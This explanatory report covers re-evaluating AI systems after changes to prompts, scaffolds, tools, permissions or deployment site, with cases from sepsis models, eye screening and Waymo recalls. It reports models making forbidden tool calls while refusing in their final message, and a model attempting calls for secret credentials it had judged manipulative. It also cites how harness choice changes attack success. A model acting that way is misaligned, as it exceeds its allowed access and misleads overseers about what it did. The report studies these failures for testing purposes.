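### A procedure for settings, prompts and memory

1. Treat every default as a tested value. The association should write its temperature, top-p and reasoning effort into each request, and confirm from the supplier's documentation that the model uses them. If the supplier fixes a value, as Moonshot does for some Kimi models, the record should give that value and the date. A change of effort needs results by difficulty as well as an average.

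2. Test each line of the prompt on each model that will receive it. The starting point is the complete text that reaches the model, including anything that other parts of the program add. Anthropic now promises a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and says it will apply changes meant for one model only to that model. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that rerunning the same template tests only whether a result repeats, so the team should also try several wordings of the tenants' requests. Thakur and colleagues found that a single rewording exposed only 30 percent of the problems with unstable results, while ten exposed 93 percent.

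3. Test sessions that someone resumes, and long ones. A tester can hold a conversation, leave it for longer than the cache lasts, return and continue for at least ten turns. The logs should show how many blocks of earlier reasoning each request contains. In Anthropic's design that number would have dropped once and then risen again, but with the bug it stayed at one. The team should also run conversations at least as long as the longest it expects and compare accuracy in the early and late turns.

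4. Run all of this on the public build, the version that users receive, with internal experiments switched off. Anthropic has said that more of its staff will use the exact public build of Claude Code. That alone might not have exposed the caching bug, because the change to the display hid it in most command-line sessions of the public version too. Testers therefore need to cover each way in which people use the product, and to read the requests that the program sends as well as the answers on the screen.

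## Checking a change of scaffold, tools or permissions

In March the housing association's assistant looked up a tenancy and drafted a reply. To book contractors as well, it needs a new tool, permission to write to a calendar, and a scaffold that shows the model the tool's result before it answers. The scaffold may change the question the model receives, and the tool may change whether the model refuses a harmful request. The permission needs a separate decision, because it can make errors more harmful even if the model doesn't make them more often.

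### What a scaffold does to a question

A test question might read, "A nurse and a builder were waiting at the clinic. Who had missed an appointment? (A) the nurse, (B) the builder, (C) the passage does not say." The right answer is C.

In a direct call, the program sends the model the system prompt and the whole question, and the model answers once.

In a reason-and-act loop, often called ReAct, the model writes a thought and names an action, such as a search or a calculation. The program carries out the action, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This repeats until the model gives an answer or reaches a limit. The question stays in the text, but a long series of results may follow it.

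When several agents cooperate, each has its own instructions, even if they all run on the same model. One agent might draft an answer, another criticise it for bias or factual errors, and the first then revise it. The agents again work on the whole question, but the critic's instructions can push the answer in a particular direction.

In map-reduce, one call divides the task into smaller questions, separate calls known as workers each answer one, and a final call merges the results. A worker might receive only the question "Which of these two people is more likely to miss an appointment?", without option C, and the final call would treat the worker's guess as evidence.

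### Four configurations on the same questions

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, David Gringras of Harvard University compared these four configurations on six models from February 2026: Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 2. He used 2,617 questions from four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Questions | What counts as safe | Change under map-reduce (percentage points) |
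|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 800 | Choosing the person the passage identifies, or "unknown" if it identifies nobody | About −8 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | Avoiding common misconceptions | −19.3 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | 500 | Refusing dangerous requests and answering harmless ones that sound dangerous | +8.4 |
| Sycophancy | 500 | Not adopting the opinion that the user has expressed | +0.4 |

Gringras registered his hypotheses and analysis plan before he collected data, which left him less room to choose an analysis because it gave an interesting result. He lists the changes he made later. For example, he added Mistral, and he added the sycophancy benchmark after realising that his original questions tested knowledge of AI rather than sycophancy.

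The full design required 62,808 runs, and he analysed 60,112 of them. Of the 2,696 he excluded, 2,000 were sycophancy answers that should have come from Gemini 3 Pro but came from the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

He also set an equivalence margin of 2 percentage points in advance, the smallest difference he thought could plausibly affect a deployment decision.

| Configuration | Safe answers | Change from a direct call (95% interval) | Number needed to harm |
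|---|---|---|---|
| Direct call | 75.9% | | |
| Reason-and-act loop | 75.1% | −0.8 (−1.2 to −0.2) | 133 |
| Draft and critic | 75.0% | −0.8 (−1.5 to −0.2) | 119 |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −7.3 (−8.1 to −6.4) | 14 |

The loop and the critic both produced small drops that are unlikely to be due to chance. But the 90 percent intervals for both lie within the 2-point margin, so Gringras counts them as equivalent to a direct call. Map-reduce is well outside that margin.

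The last column uses a measure from medicine, the number of patients who must receive a treatment before it harms one more person than the alternative would. For map-reduce, it is

$$\text{NNH} = \frac{1}{0.759 - 0.686} = \frac{1}{0.073} \approx 14$$

A company that sent this mix of questions through map-reduce would therefore get about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions, or 730 for every 10,000. The rate depends on the mix, and on TruthfulQA alone it is one for every 5 questions.

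The number needed to harm also reflects only the net change. In Gringras's control test of factual questions about AI, map-reduce changed whether the answer was right on 30.9 percent of the questions. The average fell by only 0.8 points because nearly as many answers became right as became wrong.

### How the workers lost the answer options

Gringras traced the text passed between calls in 150 map-reduce runs. In 75 of them, the text sent for splitting contained markers for answer options, but only eight of the 423 resulting worker inputs contained any. The final call received the whole question with its options and chose one, so the output looked normal.

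This loss seems to have mattered most on questions like the one about the clinic. When a BBQ passage did not identify anyone, DeepSeek gave a biased answer 2.7 percent of the time in a direct call and 28.9 percent under map-reduce.

To test the explanation, Gringras ran 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA questions again with the options added to every worker's prompt.

| Model | Safe answers, direct call | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored |
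|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 |

Restoring the options recovered 91 percent of Opus's loss, 40 percent of GPT-5.2's and none of Llama's. Missing options therefore explain much of the fall for some models, but something else contributed. The added text also told workers to consider the options, so the experiment does not fully isolate the effect of the options.

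A team can infer little about the risk from the name "map-reduce", because another version may keep the question intact. Gringras tried a version built with LangChain, a common toolkit, that also showed workers the original question. On 50 BBQ questions, DeepSeek's accuracy fell by 4 points with that version and by 28 with his own. The sample is small, but the difference is large. Before testing a scaffold, the team should read what each call receives and check that the instructions and the tenant's full request get through.

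### Question format and scoring

Losing the options turns a multiple-choice question into an open-ended one, so Gringras measured the effect of format separately by giving five models 220 matched questions in both forms.

| Benchmark | Safe or correct, multiple choice | Safe or correct, open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% |
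| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% |

The models looked safer but less knowledgeable on open questions than on multiple-choice ones. These gaps may reflect scoring as well as format, because a program read the multiple-choice letters while another model judged the open answers. Testers normally change format and scoring together, so a team that compares a supplier's multiple-choice score with its own open-ended test may see a difference of this size even if the model behaves no differently.

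Scoring errors can also make scaffolds appear to differ. One of Gringras's scoring programs searched for a single capital letter and sometimes counted the word "I", as in "I can determine that", as the chosen option. One scaffold tended to produce long answers and another gave single letters, so the error contributed to a 48-point gap between them on the factual control test. The gap fell to 15 points after he fixed the error. He found it by reading the raw answers; statistical checks had not revealed it.

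### Opposite effects in one average

The 2-point equivalence result for the critic offers limited reassurance, because the critic improved scores on TruthfulQA and sycophancy but made the models too cautious on BBQ. On BBQ passages that identified the right person, accuracy fell from 84.9 to 67.9 percent. A similar reviewer might lead the housing association's assistant to say that it cannot tell who is responsible for a repair, even when the tenancy record states it clearly.

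A further experiment suggests that the critic's instructions matter more than the extra calls. All three versions of a scaffold made the same four calls. BBQ accuracy changed by less than 4 points for every model with minimal instructions, but fell for all six with aggressive instructions to look for bias, from 2.3 points for Opus to 22 for Mistral. Rewording the critic's instructions therefore requires a new test, even if the scaffold's structure stays the same.

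Models can also react to the same scaffold in opposite ways. These are the shares of sycophancy questions on which each model resisted the user's opinion:

| Model | Direct call | Map-reduce | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |
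| All five | 33.8% | 34.2% | +0.4 |

The average across models hardly changed, but individual models can differ from it. Opus resisted sycophancy far more often than Llama in direct calls, but at almost the same rate under map-reduce. One possible reason is that some models copied the user's politics or opinions into the workers' questions. Opus did this for about half the questions and Llama for about a quarter, and sycophantic answers were more common when the details were copied. Gringras looked for this pattern after seeing the results, so the explanation is tentative.

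A buyer might still want one safety score for each model. Gringras estimated how repeatable such a score would be with a generalizability coefficient. Suppose each model's score is its average over all four configurations and all four benchmarks. The models' averages differ partly because some models really are safer, and partly because this choice of scaffolds and benchmarks happened to favour some of them. The coefficient is the share of the variance that comes from lasting differences:

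$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{model}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{model}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

A $G$ of 1 would mean that other scaffolds and benchmarks would give the same ranking, and a $G$ of 0 would mean that the ranking is due entirely to chance. Gringras estimated $G$ at 0.251 and the lasting variance at about 0.00069, a standard deviation of 2.6 points. These figures imply an error with a standard deviation of about 4.5 points, so chance accounts for more of the variation than lasting differences do.

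However, the 95 percent interval for $G$ is 0 to 0.879, mainly because the calculation uses only five models. The data fit a useless overall safety score about as well as a very good one. The study therefore does not prove that such scores are unreliable, but it does not support approving a release based on one either. Gringras estimates that even using eight scaffolds and twelve benchmarks would raise $G$ only to 0.51.

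### How far these results reach

*Safety Under Scaffolding* is a preprint by a single author. He built the test software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models he tested, so small choices in the software may have suited that model. When he left Opus out, the fall under map-reduce shrank from 7.3 points to 5.6, and the small falls for the loop and the critic were no longer statistically significant. The benchmarks cover bias, sycophancy, truthfulness and over-refusal, and do not directly measure dangerous knowledge or hacking.

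The reason-and-act loop had a small effect, but it was tested under especially narrow conditions. Its only tools were a calculator, a notepad and a search of the question's own text, and the models used a tool in only about a quarter of runs. None of these tools could reach a customer's records or change anything outside the test. The result is therefore weak evidence about an assistant that can book a contractor.

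Studies with more realistic tools also find that averages hide large effects. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models on rules of conduct for banks under five harnesses (scaffolds). The average rate of correct handling varied only from 87.3 to 92.1 percent. One Qwen model was the most compliant of the four (93.6 percent) when a reviewer checked its work, and the least compliant (82.1 percent) when it had to search for the policy. With 156 cases for each combination, the evidence that harnesses affect models differently was suggestive but not conclusive.

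The differences are larger for attacks. In *HarnessRisk* (2026), changing the harness changed the success rate of attacks on the same model by more than a factor of four. GLM-5.2 was the safest model in one harness and MiniMax M3 was the safest in two others, so a company could choose the wrong model by relying on a ranking someone else made in a different harness.

Better models may not solve this problem. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) found that, among coding agents, the choice of harness affected the safety of stronger models more than that of weaker ones. It also found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3.8-Max, run in the same harness, both completed 97.2 percent of the ordinary tasks, but the success rate of attacks differed by 39.3 percentage points. Based on similar findings, *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) recommends repeating the safety tests on the complete agent whenever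 the model, its instructions, its tools or the logic connecting them changes. Pairwise testing can help a team that supports many such combinations choose which to test.

### Refusing in chat and acting with tools

Developers have mostly tested whether models refuse harmful requests by reading what the models write. A model with tools can also do harm through a tool call, a structured instruction that the surrounding program carries out. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) describes earlier work by Kumar and colleagues in which a browser agent built on GPT-4o pursued 98 of 100 harmful tasks after people reworded the requests, although the model refused the same requests in chat.

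Cartagena and Teixeira tested six newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, with imitation tools for work in areas such as finance, education and law. They analysed 17,420 runs and recorded the final message and every tool call. In 219 cases, about 5 percent of the harmful scenarios, a model refused in its final message after it had already made the forbidden call, even when the system prompt told it to check that each action was authorised. A tester who read only the final message would have marked all 219 as refusals. Some of these calls may have been exploratory, but 167 of the cases involved a single forbidden call.

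The system prompt had a large effect. GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls in 31 percent of harmful scenarios with a neutral prompt, 73 percent with the safety reminder and 16 percent with a prompt that encouraged tool use. Claude's figures for the same prompts were 80, 95 and 74 percent.

In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) separated the steps between a chat and a tool call by giving eight models the same harmful requests under several conditions. In the third column below, the models could see the tools but were told to reply in words.

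| Model | Refused in chat | Refused with agent instructions, no tools | Refused with tools visible | Refused when told to use a tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 99.0% | 78.7% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5% | 80.6% | 64.2% | 45.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 78.0% |
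| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 92.1% | 85.7% | 67.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 79.4% |

Telling a model that it was an agent made little consistent difference. Showing it the tools lowered refusals for every model, and telling it to use one lowered them further. The chat results give little idea of how far refusals would fall. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-12B refused at almost the same rate in chat, but Gemma refused about eight times as often as Llama when told to act. As in Gringras's study of formats, the scoring differed, with a model judging the chat replies and a program searching for harmful tool calls. The visible tools included the ones needed for the harmful task, so these figures do not show that an unrelated tool, such as a booking calendar, would lower refusals.

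In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) considered only the requests that each model had refused in chat. With tools available, between 10 percent (Command R 7B) and 52 percent (Qwen3-14B) of those requests led to an unsafe tool call. Gupta and colleagues adapted much of their design from Cartagena and Teixeira, so the two studies are not fully independent. Also, the prompts used with tools named particular tools, but the chat prompts did not.

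The 10 percent figure is easy to misread, because a model can appear safe when it seldom uses its tools. Command R called a tool for only 11 percent of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also called tools for only 40 percent of legitimate requests, compared with 83 percent for Llama-3.1-70B. Claude led in the study by Cartagena and Teixeira for a similar reason. With the neutral prompt, it made no calls in 74 percent of the harmful scenarios. When the models did make at least one call, all six avoided forbidden calls in only 11 to 24 percent of cases.

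Models that handle images show the same weakness. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) found more failures to refuse harmful requests with tools than without on three benchmarks. It suggests this is partly because the harmful request becomes less prominent as tool results accumulate. Sending the original request and image to the model again before its final answer partly restored the refusals.

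The housing association already plans to check refusals on 500 harmful requests. It should run these requests with the booking tool and the tenancy lookup attached, and score the log of tool calls as well as the replies. It should also write some harmful requests that the assistant could fulfil only by using the tools, such as a man's request for his former partner's new address. An equal number of legitimate requests that need the tools would show whether the assistant is recognising harmful requests or just avoiding its tools.

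### What a new permission changes

A test measures how often a model makes a mistake, but the resulting harm also depends on what the tools let the model do and whether anyone can intervene first. Cartagena and Teixeira point out that people can filter or ignore harmful text, but a forbidden tool call may have irreversible consequences as soon as it runs.

Suppose the association handles 2,000 requests a month and the assistant opens the wrong tenancy for 0.5 percent of them. It has read-only access, so each mistake produces a draft with the wrong details, and staff catch nine in ten of these drafts. Staff then ask for the assistant to have write access so that it can update phone numbers and visit notes itself. These changes take effect before anyone reads the draft.

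| Each month | Read access | Write access |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tenancies opened | 10 | 10 |
| Mistakes caught before they take effect | 9 | 0 |
| Mistakes that take effect | 1 | 10 |
| Staff time to correct each one | 0.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Total time | 0.5 hours | 30 hours |

The model is as accurate as before, but its mistakes now take up 60 times as much time. Repeating the March accuracy test would not reveal this. The pass mark is now wrong too. The board accepted an increase of up to one percentage point in wrong tenancies, which is 20 more a month. Those would take up about one extra hour with read access and 60 with write access.

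To keep the time lost to errors at its old level through accuracy alone, the assistant would have to open the wrong tenancy only once in 12,000 requests. The team would need roughly 36,000 test requests without a single error to show this, because when a test finds no errors in $n$ requests, the highest error rate still plausible at 95 percent confidence is about $3/n$. Changing the permission is easier. If staff approve each update before it takes effect and still catch nine in ten errors, the time lost falls to 3 hours. If the database also keeps the old values, so that correcting a record takes half an hour, the time lost returns to its old level of half an hour.

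However, an average does not capture the worst case. In one of Cartagena and Teixeira's control runs, DeepSeek was asked only to check a single setting. It retrieved that setting correctly, but then made a second call that named no setting and so requested the entire configuration. With read access, a call like this can disclose every tenant's details, and nobody can undo a disclosure. With write access, an update that names no tenant might overwrite every record. The tool should therefore reject any call that does not identify exactly one tenancy.

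Limits of this kind belong in the tool, because a model may keep attempting what it is not allowed to do. When Cartagena and Teixeira's software blocked forbidden calls, they detected no drop in how often the models attempted them, though the experiment could have missed a drop smaller than about 10 points. Blocking did reduce how often private data appeared in the replies, by 6 to 31 percentage points. In one run, Claude wrote in its reasoning that the request was manipulation and that the tools had their own access controls, then went ahead with calls for four secret credentials. The software blocked the calls, which would have released the credentials if no controls had been in place.

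The association should also search the March logs for updates that the assistant attempted and the database refused. The testers may have counted those runs as harmless because no record changed, but with write access the same calls would succeed. An administrator can change the database account without changing the text that reaches the model, and comparing prompts will not reveal that change. The permissions line in the configuration record should therefore come from the account's rights, not from the tool's description.

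## Checking a move to a new site, population or physical setting

An organisation can change a system's configuration without changing any of its files, by running it somewhere else. If the housing association lent its assistant to a landlord in another city, the weights, prompt and permissions could stay the same, but the tenants, the buildings and the staff who read the drafts would differ. Hospitals and driverless cars offer better evidence about such moves than housing offices, because someone usually records the outcome, as a diagnosis or a traffic citation.

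### Why models with equal scores differ after a move

A model learns whatever features predict the right answer in its training data, including some that work only there. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, cite a model for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn around the lesions they considered cancerous, so the ink helped predict cancer in those images. The ink would be missing in a clinic where the model sees the lesion before any doctor has marked it.

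D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure. The ink may reflect things the doctor knew that the photograph doesn't show, so a model that ignored it could score worse on the original images. Training for the best score on those images would then teach the model to rely on the ink.

A training process is underspecified if it can return many models that score about equally well on fresh data from the same source. The training data then give no reason to prefer a sound model over an unsound one. This becomes a problem when the models behave differently elsewhere.

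A small example shows how. Suppose a hospital uses one brand of scanner for patients with a disease and another brand for everyone else. Let $x_1$ be a real sign of the disease and $x_2$ the brand of scanner, each recorded as +1 or −1. The model diagnoses the disease when this score is positive:

$$s = w x_1 + (1-w)x_2$$

At this hospital $x_1$ and $x_2$ always agree, so $s = x_1$ for any $w$, and every model with $w$ between 0 and 1 is always right. At a second hospital, which assigns scanners at random, a model with $w = 0.6$ is still always right, but one with $w = 0.4$ follows the scanner and is right only half the time. No test on the first hospital's patients can distinguish these two models, however many patients it includes.

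An arbitrary choice, such as the random seed, can determine which solution a neural network reaches in training. D'Amour and colleagues trained models that differed only in choices like this, for tasks in computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records. In every area they found models with nearly equal ordinary scores that performed differently on stress tests, which measure behaviour the ordinary score doesn't. A structural failure would instead have made all the models worse in the same way.

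A hospital's validation therefore applies only to the set of weights tested. If the supplier retrains the model, the new version may behave differently on the hospital's patients even if it matches the old benchmark score. The study covered predictive models from 2020 and earlier, so it does not show how much today's large language models vary in this way.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US supplier of hospital record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Outside researchers, including a group led by Andrew Wong in 2021, then tested it on their own patients, and several found that it performed poorly.

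The usual measure in these studies is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, outside tests of the first version gave AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83.

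Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest that one reason was the model's use of antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors usually order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the order, like the ink around a lesion, reflects a doctor's judgment and comes too late for an early warning.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can fine-tune on their own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first version. Wong and colleagues tested the second version on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems, all of which had fine-tuned it first. About 3.3 percent of the visits involved sepsis.

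| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis rate among the patients analysed | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The second version beat the first at every site, but the same score meant different things at different sites. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60 percent of its cases, so it would have caught fewer with Emory's threshold of 37. Fine-tuning gave each system its own weights, so these figures don't show how one unchanged model would perform at different sites. The differences remained despite local fine-tuning.

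MetroHealth had the highest AUC, yet a smaller share of its flagged patients had sepsis than in Oregon. The reason is that sepsis was rarer there. The share depends on the sensitivity (the proportion of cases the model catches), the specificity (the proportion of other patients it correctly leaves alone) and the rate of sepsis, $r$:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times r}{\text{sensitivity} \times r + (1-\text{specificity})(1-r)}$$

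At MetroHealth, the model had a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.96, and 20 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. With the same sensitivity and specificity but Oregon's sepsis rate of 6.4 percent, about 51 percent would have had it. Moving a model to a healthier population can therefore, by itself, lead to many more false alarms for each correct one.

The last row of the table reflects how fast each laboratory works. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour of a visit if the patient has no blood count yet. Wong and colleagues followed this advice by excluding patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that time, which removed almost a third of the cases at Michigan. The AUC does not cover those patients, and a hospital with a slow laboratory will have more of them.

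### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, so screening programmes photograph the back of the eye to look for early signs of damage. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) tested a deep-learning system on 25,326 images from Thailand's national programme. All the images were clear enough to grade, so the test provided no evidence about patients whose photographs came out blurred or dark.

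Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics that used Google's system. They found that the clinic setting affected the model's performance, the nurses' work and the patients' experience. The factors included lighting, rejected images and internet speed.

A test on stored, gradable images would not reveal problems with lighting, rejected images or connection speed at a new site. A nurse who cannot darken the room may get a poor photograph. If the system rejects it, she has to take another or send the patient elsewhere. If the system runs on a distant server, a slow connection delays everyone in the queue. Rejections also mean that accuracy on accepted images overstates how many patients get a correct reading, which is only about 86 in 100 if a system reads 95 percent of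 accepted images correctly but rejects one in ten.

*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* describes a trial that ran in Thailand from December 2018 to March 2020 and analysed 7,651 patients. The system gave its reading while the patient was present and identified sight-threatening disease with 94.7 percent accuracy. About 31.5 percent of patients were referred, for reasons that included ungradable images and poor eyesight as well as disease.

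Retina specialists also checked every image as a safety measure. The accuracy figure describes the system alone, but both the system and the specialists protected the patients. A clinic that used the system without the specialists would be running a configuration that the trial did not test.

### Operational design domains

Makers of driverless cars state the limits of a test result more explicitly than most. An operational design domain lists the conditions in which a vehicle may drive itself, such as the area, road types, speeds, weather and time of day. Epic's advice about the first hour similarly specifies when a hospital should not rely on the score.

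A car at Level 4 on the industry's scale of automation does all the driving itself, but only in restricted areas or conditions, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). If something fails, the car has to stop safely on its own, because there is no driver to take over.

A car therefore has to recognise the edge of its domain and respond to it properly. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, found a fault in the response. After severe weather in San Antonio, one of its cars entered an impassable flooded road. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, says that on faster roads a car might slow but not stop after detecting a lane that could be too flooded to cross. A test that checked only whether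 the car detects standing water would not have found this fault.

The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026). Waymo had no permanent remedy yet, so it narrowed the conditions its vehicles could operate in, tightening its weather limits and updating its maps by 20 April (NHTSA, 2026). In June, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles because they might enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and continue at speed. It again changed the scope of operations while it developed a remedy (NHTSA, 2026).

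Narrowing the domain is quick and needs no new model, but it works best for conditions that the operator can know in advance, such as a forecast storm or a mapped construction site. It works less well for police hand signals, because the operator can't predict where an officer will step into the road. In November 2026, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because they had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

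### Waymo and school buses

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus showing its stop signals and stay stopped. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped and then drove on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains the company's explanation. The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. A software release dated 20 August, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software could classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the bus's way and make it drive on.

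Waymo traced the first known case to 22 September. It found the cause in October, sent a fix to all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, and decided on a recall in December. It knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

In November 2025, the Austin school district proposed a change of domain, asking Waymo to stop operating while children were being picked up and dropped off. It cited 19 incidents. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025) shows that NHTSA wrote to Waymo to ask whether it had done so. A district spokesperson said Waymo had refused, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

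Waymo replied that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers, and pointed out that the district had been recording more than 10,000 violations by human drivers a year. But Austin has far more human drivers than robotaxis, so the totals alone cannot show which are safer. The useful comparison is violations per encounter with a stopped bus. If the robotaxis' rate is lower, removing them could lead to more violations, since people would drive some of those journeys themselves.

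Incidents continued after the fix. According to NTSB's preliminary account, a Waymo car in Austin stopped on 12 January 2026 for a bus that was loading pupils and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. On this evidence, the software had stopped the car correctly and the error came from the assistant, who was part of the configuration, so a test of the car alone could not have found it.

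In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's remedy was adequate, because most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo said the installation was complete. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026).

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo had prepared its cars to treat dark signals as four-way stops, and sometimes to request confirmation from a remote assistant that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that requests for confirmation spiked and created a backlog. Cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

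A backlog like this can grow quickly even if every request is easy. If the assistants can answer 600 requests an hour and 900 arrive each hour, 600 requests will be waiting after two hours, and the next car will wait an hour for a reply.

Wang (2026) reports in *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* that city officials, citing Waymo's data, counted nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. But Waymo told the California regulator in a filing that 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area during the peak of the outage, so SFCTA's figure probably counts stoppages, with some cars stopping more than once.

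SFCTA also reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases, that an ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and that Waymo cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. The city's transport agency, SFMTA, told the regulator that the city's records are incomplete, so the full effect may have been larger.

Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and they worked in smaller outages. This outage involved more cars and more dark junctions at the same time. Testing one car at one dark junction, or a thousand cars one after another, would not have revealed the problem. Anyone who moves a system to a larger site should therefore list what the copies share, such as remote staff or a network connection, and test how it copes when all the copies need it at once.

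### Local validation and shadow runs

Local validation means testing the system on cases from the place that plans to use it. A hospital can often start with past records, excluding any it used for fine-tuning. It can then do a shadow run, in which the system processes live cases but nobody acts on its output.

The number of cases depends on how precise the answer has to be. To estimate a sensitivity $p$ to within a margin $m$ at 95 percent confidence, a team needs about

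$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

cases of the condition. The table assumes a true sensitivity of 60 percent, a sepsis rate of 3.3 percent and a hospital with 1,000 visits a month.

| Margin | Sepsis cases | Visits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 93 | about 2,800 | 3 months |
| ±5 points | 369 | about 11,200 | 11 months |
| ±3 points | 1,025 | about 31,100 | 2 years and 7 months |

Patients with sepsis should be counted separately for each subgroup. Wong and colleagues checked results by age, sex, race and ethnicity and found no major differences beyond those that tracked each group's rate of sepsis. But MetroHealth's 103,818 visits included only 30 Asian patients with sepsis, which gives a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. A hospital should start with the groups that are common among its own patients but rare in the earlier tests. Oregon's data included 53 Black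 patients with sepsis and Emory's included 1,074, so a hospital that serves a population like Emory's would learn little about many of its patients from Oregon's results.

The team then has to compare the system with the recorded diagnosis and check that it improves on what staff already do. Wong and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis using only scores from before a doctor had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. The AUC fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, which suggests that the second version does not just reflect the doctors' actions.

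The comparison should also include staff workload. At the chosen thresholds, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each one that correctly predicted sepsis within 12 hours. A hospital can silence repeat alerts for some hours, but this does not make the remaining ones more accurate. The team should also count every case where the system gave no usable answer, for example because an image was too dark or a blood test was late.

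A shadow run is especially useful when a system's alerts can affect the outcome it predicts. In the sepsis study, a case counted only if doctors had ordered a culture and antibiotics. An alert might prompt a doctor to order both, and the alert would then count as a correct prediction. A shadow run prevents this because nobody sees the alerts. Wong and colleagues say that running both versions silently would have been ideal, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care, so only the old version ran in the background after the switch. The rate of sepsis stayed close to its earlier level at all four sites, which makes a large distortion less likely.

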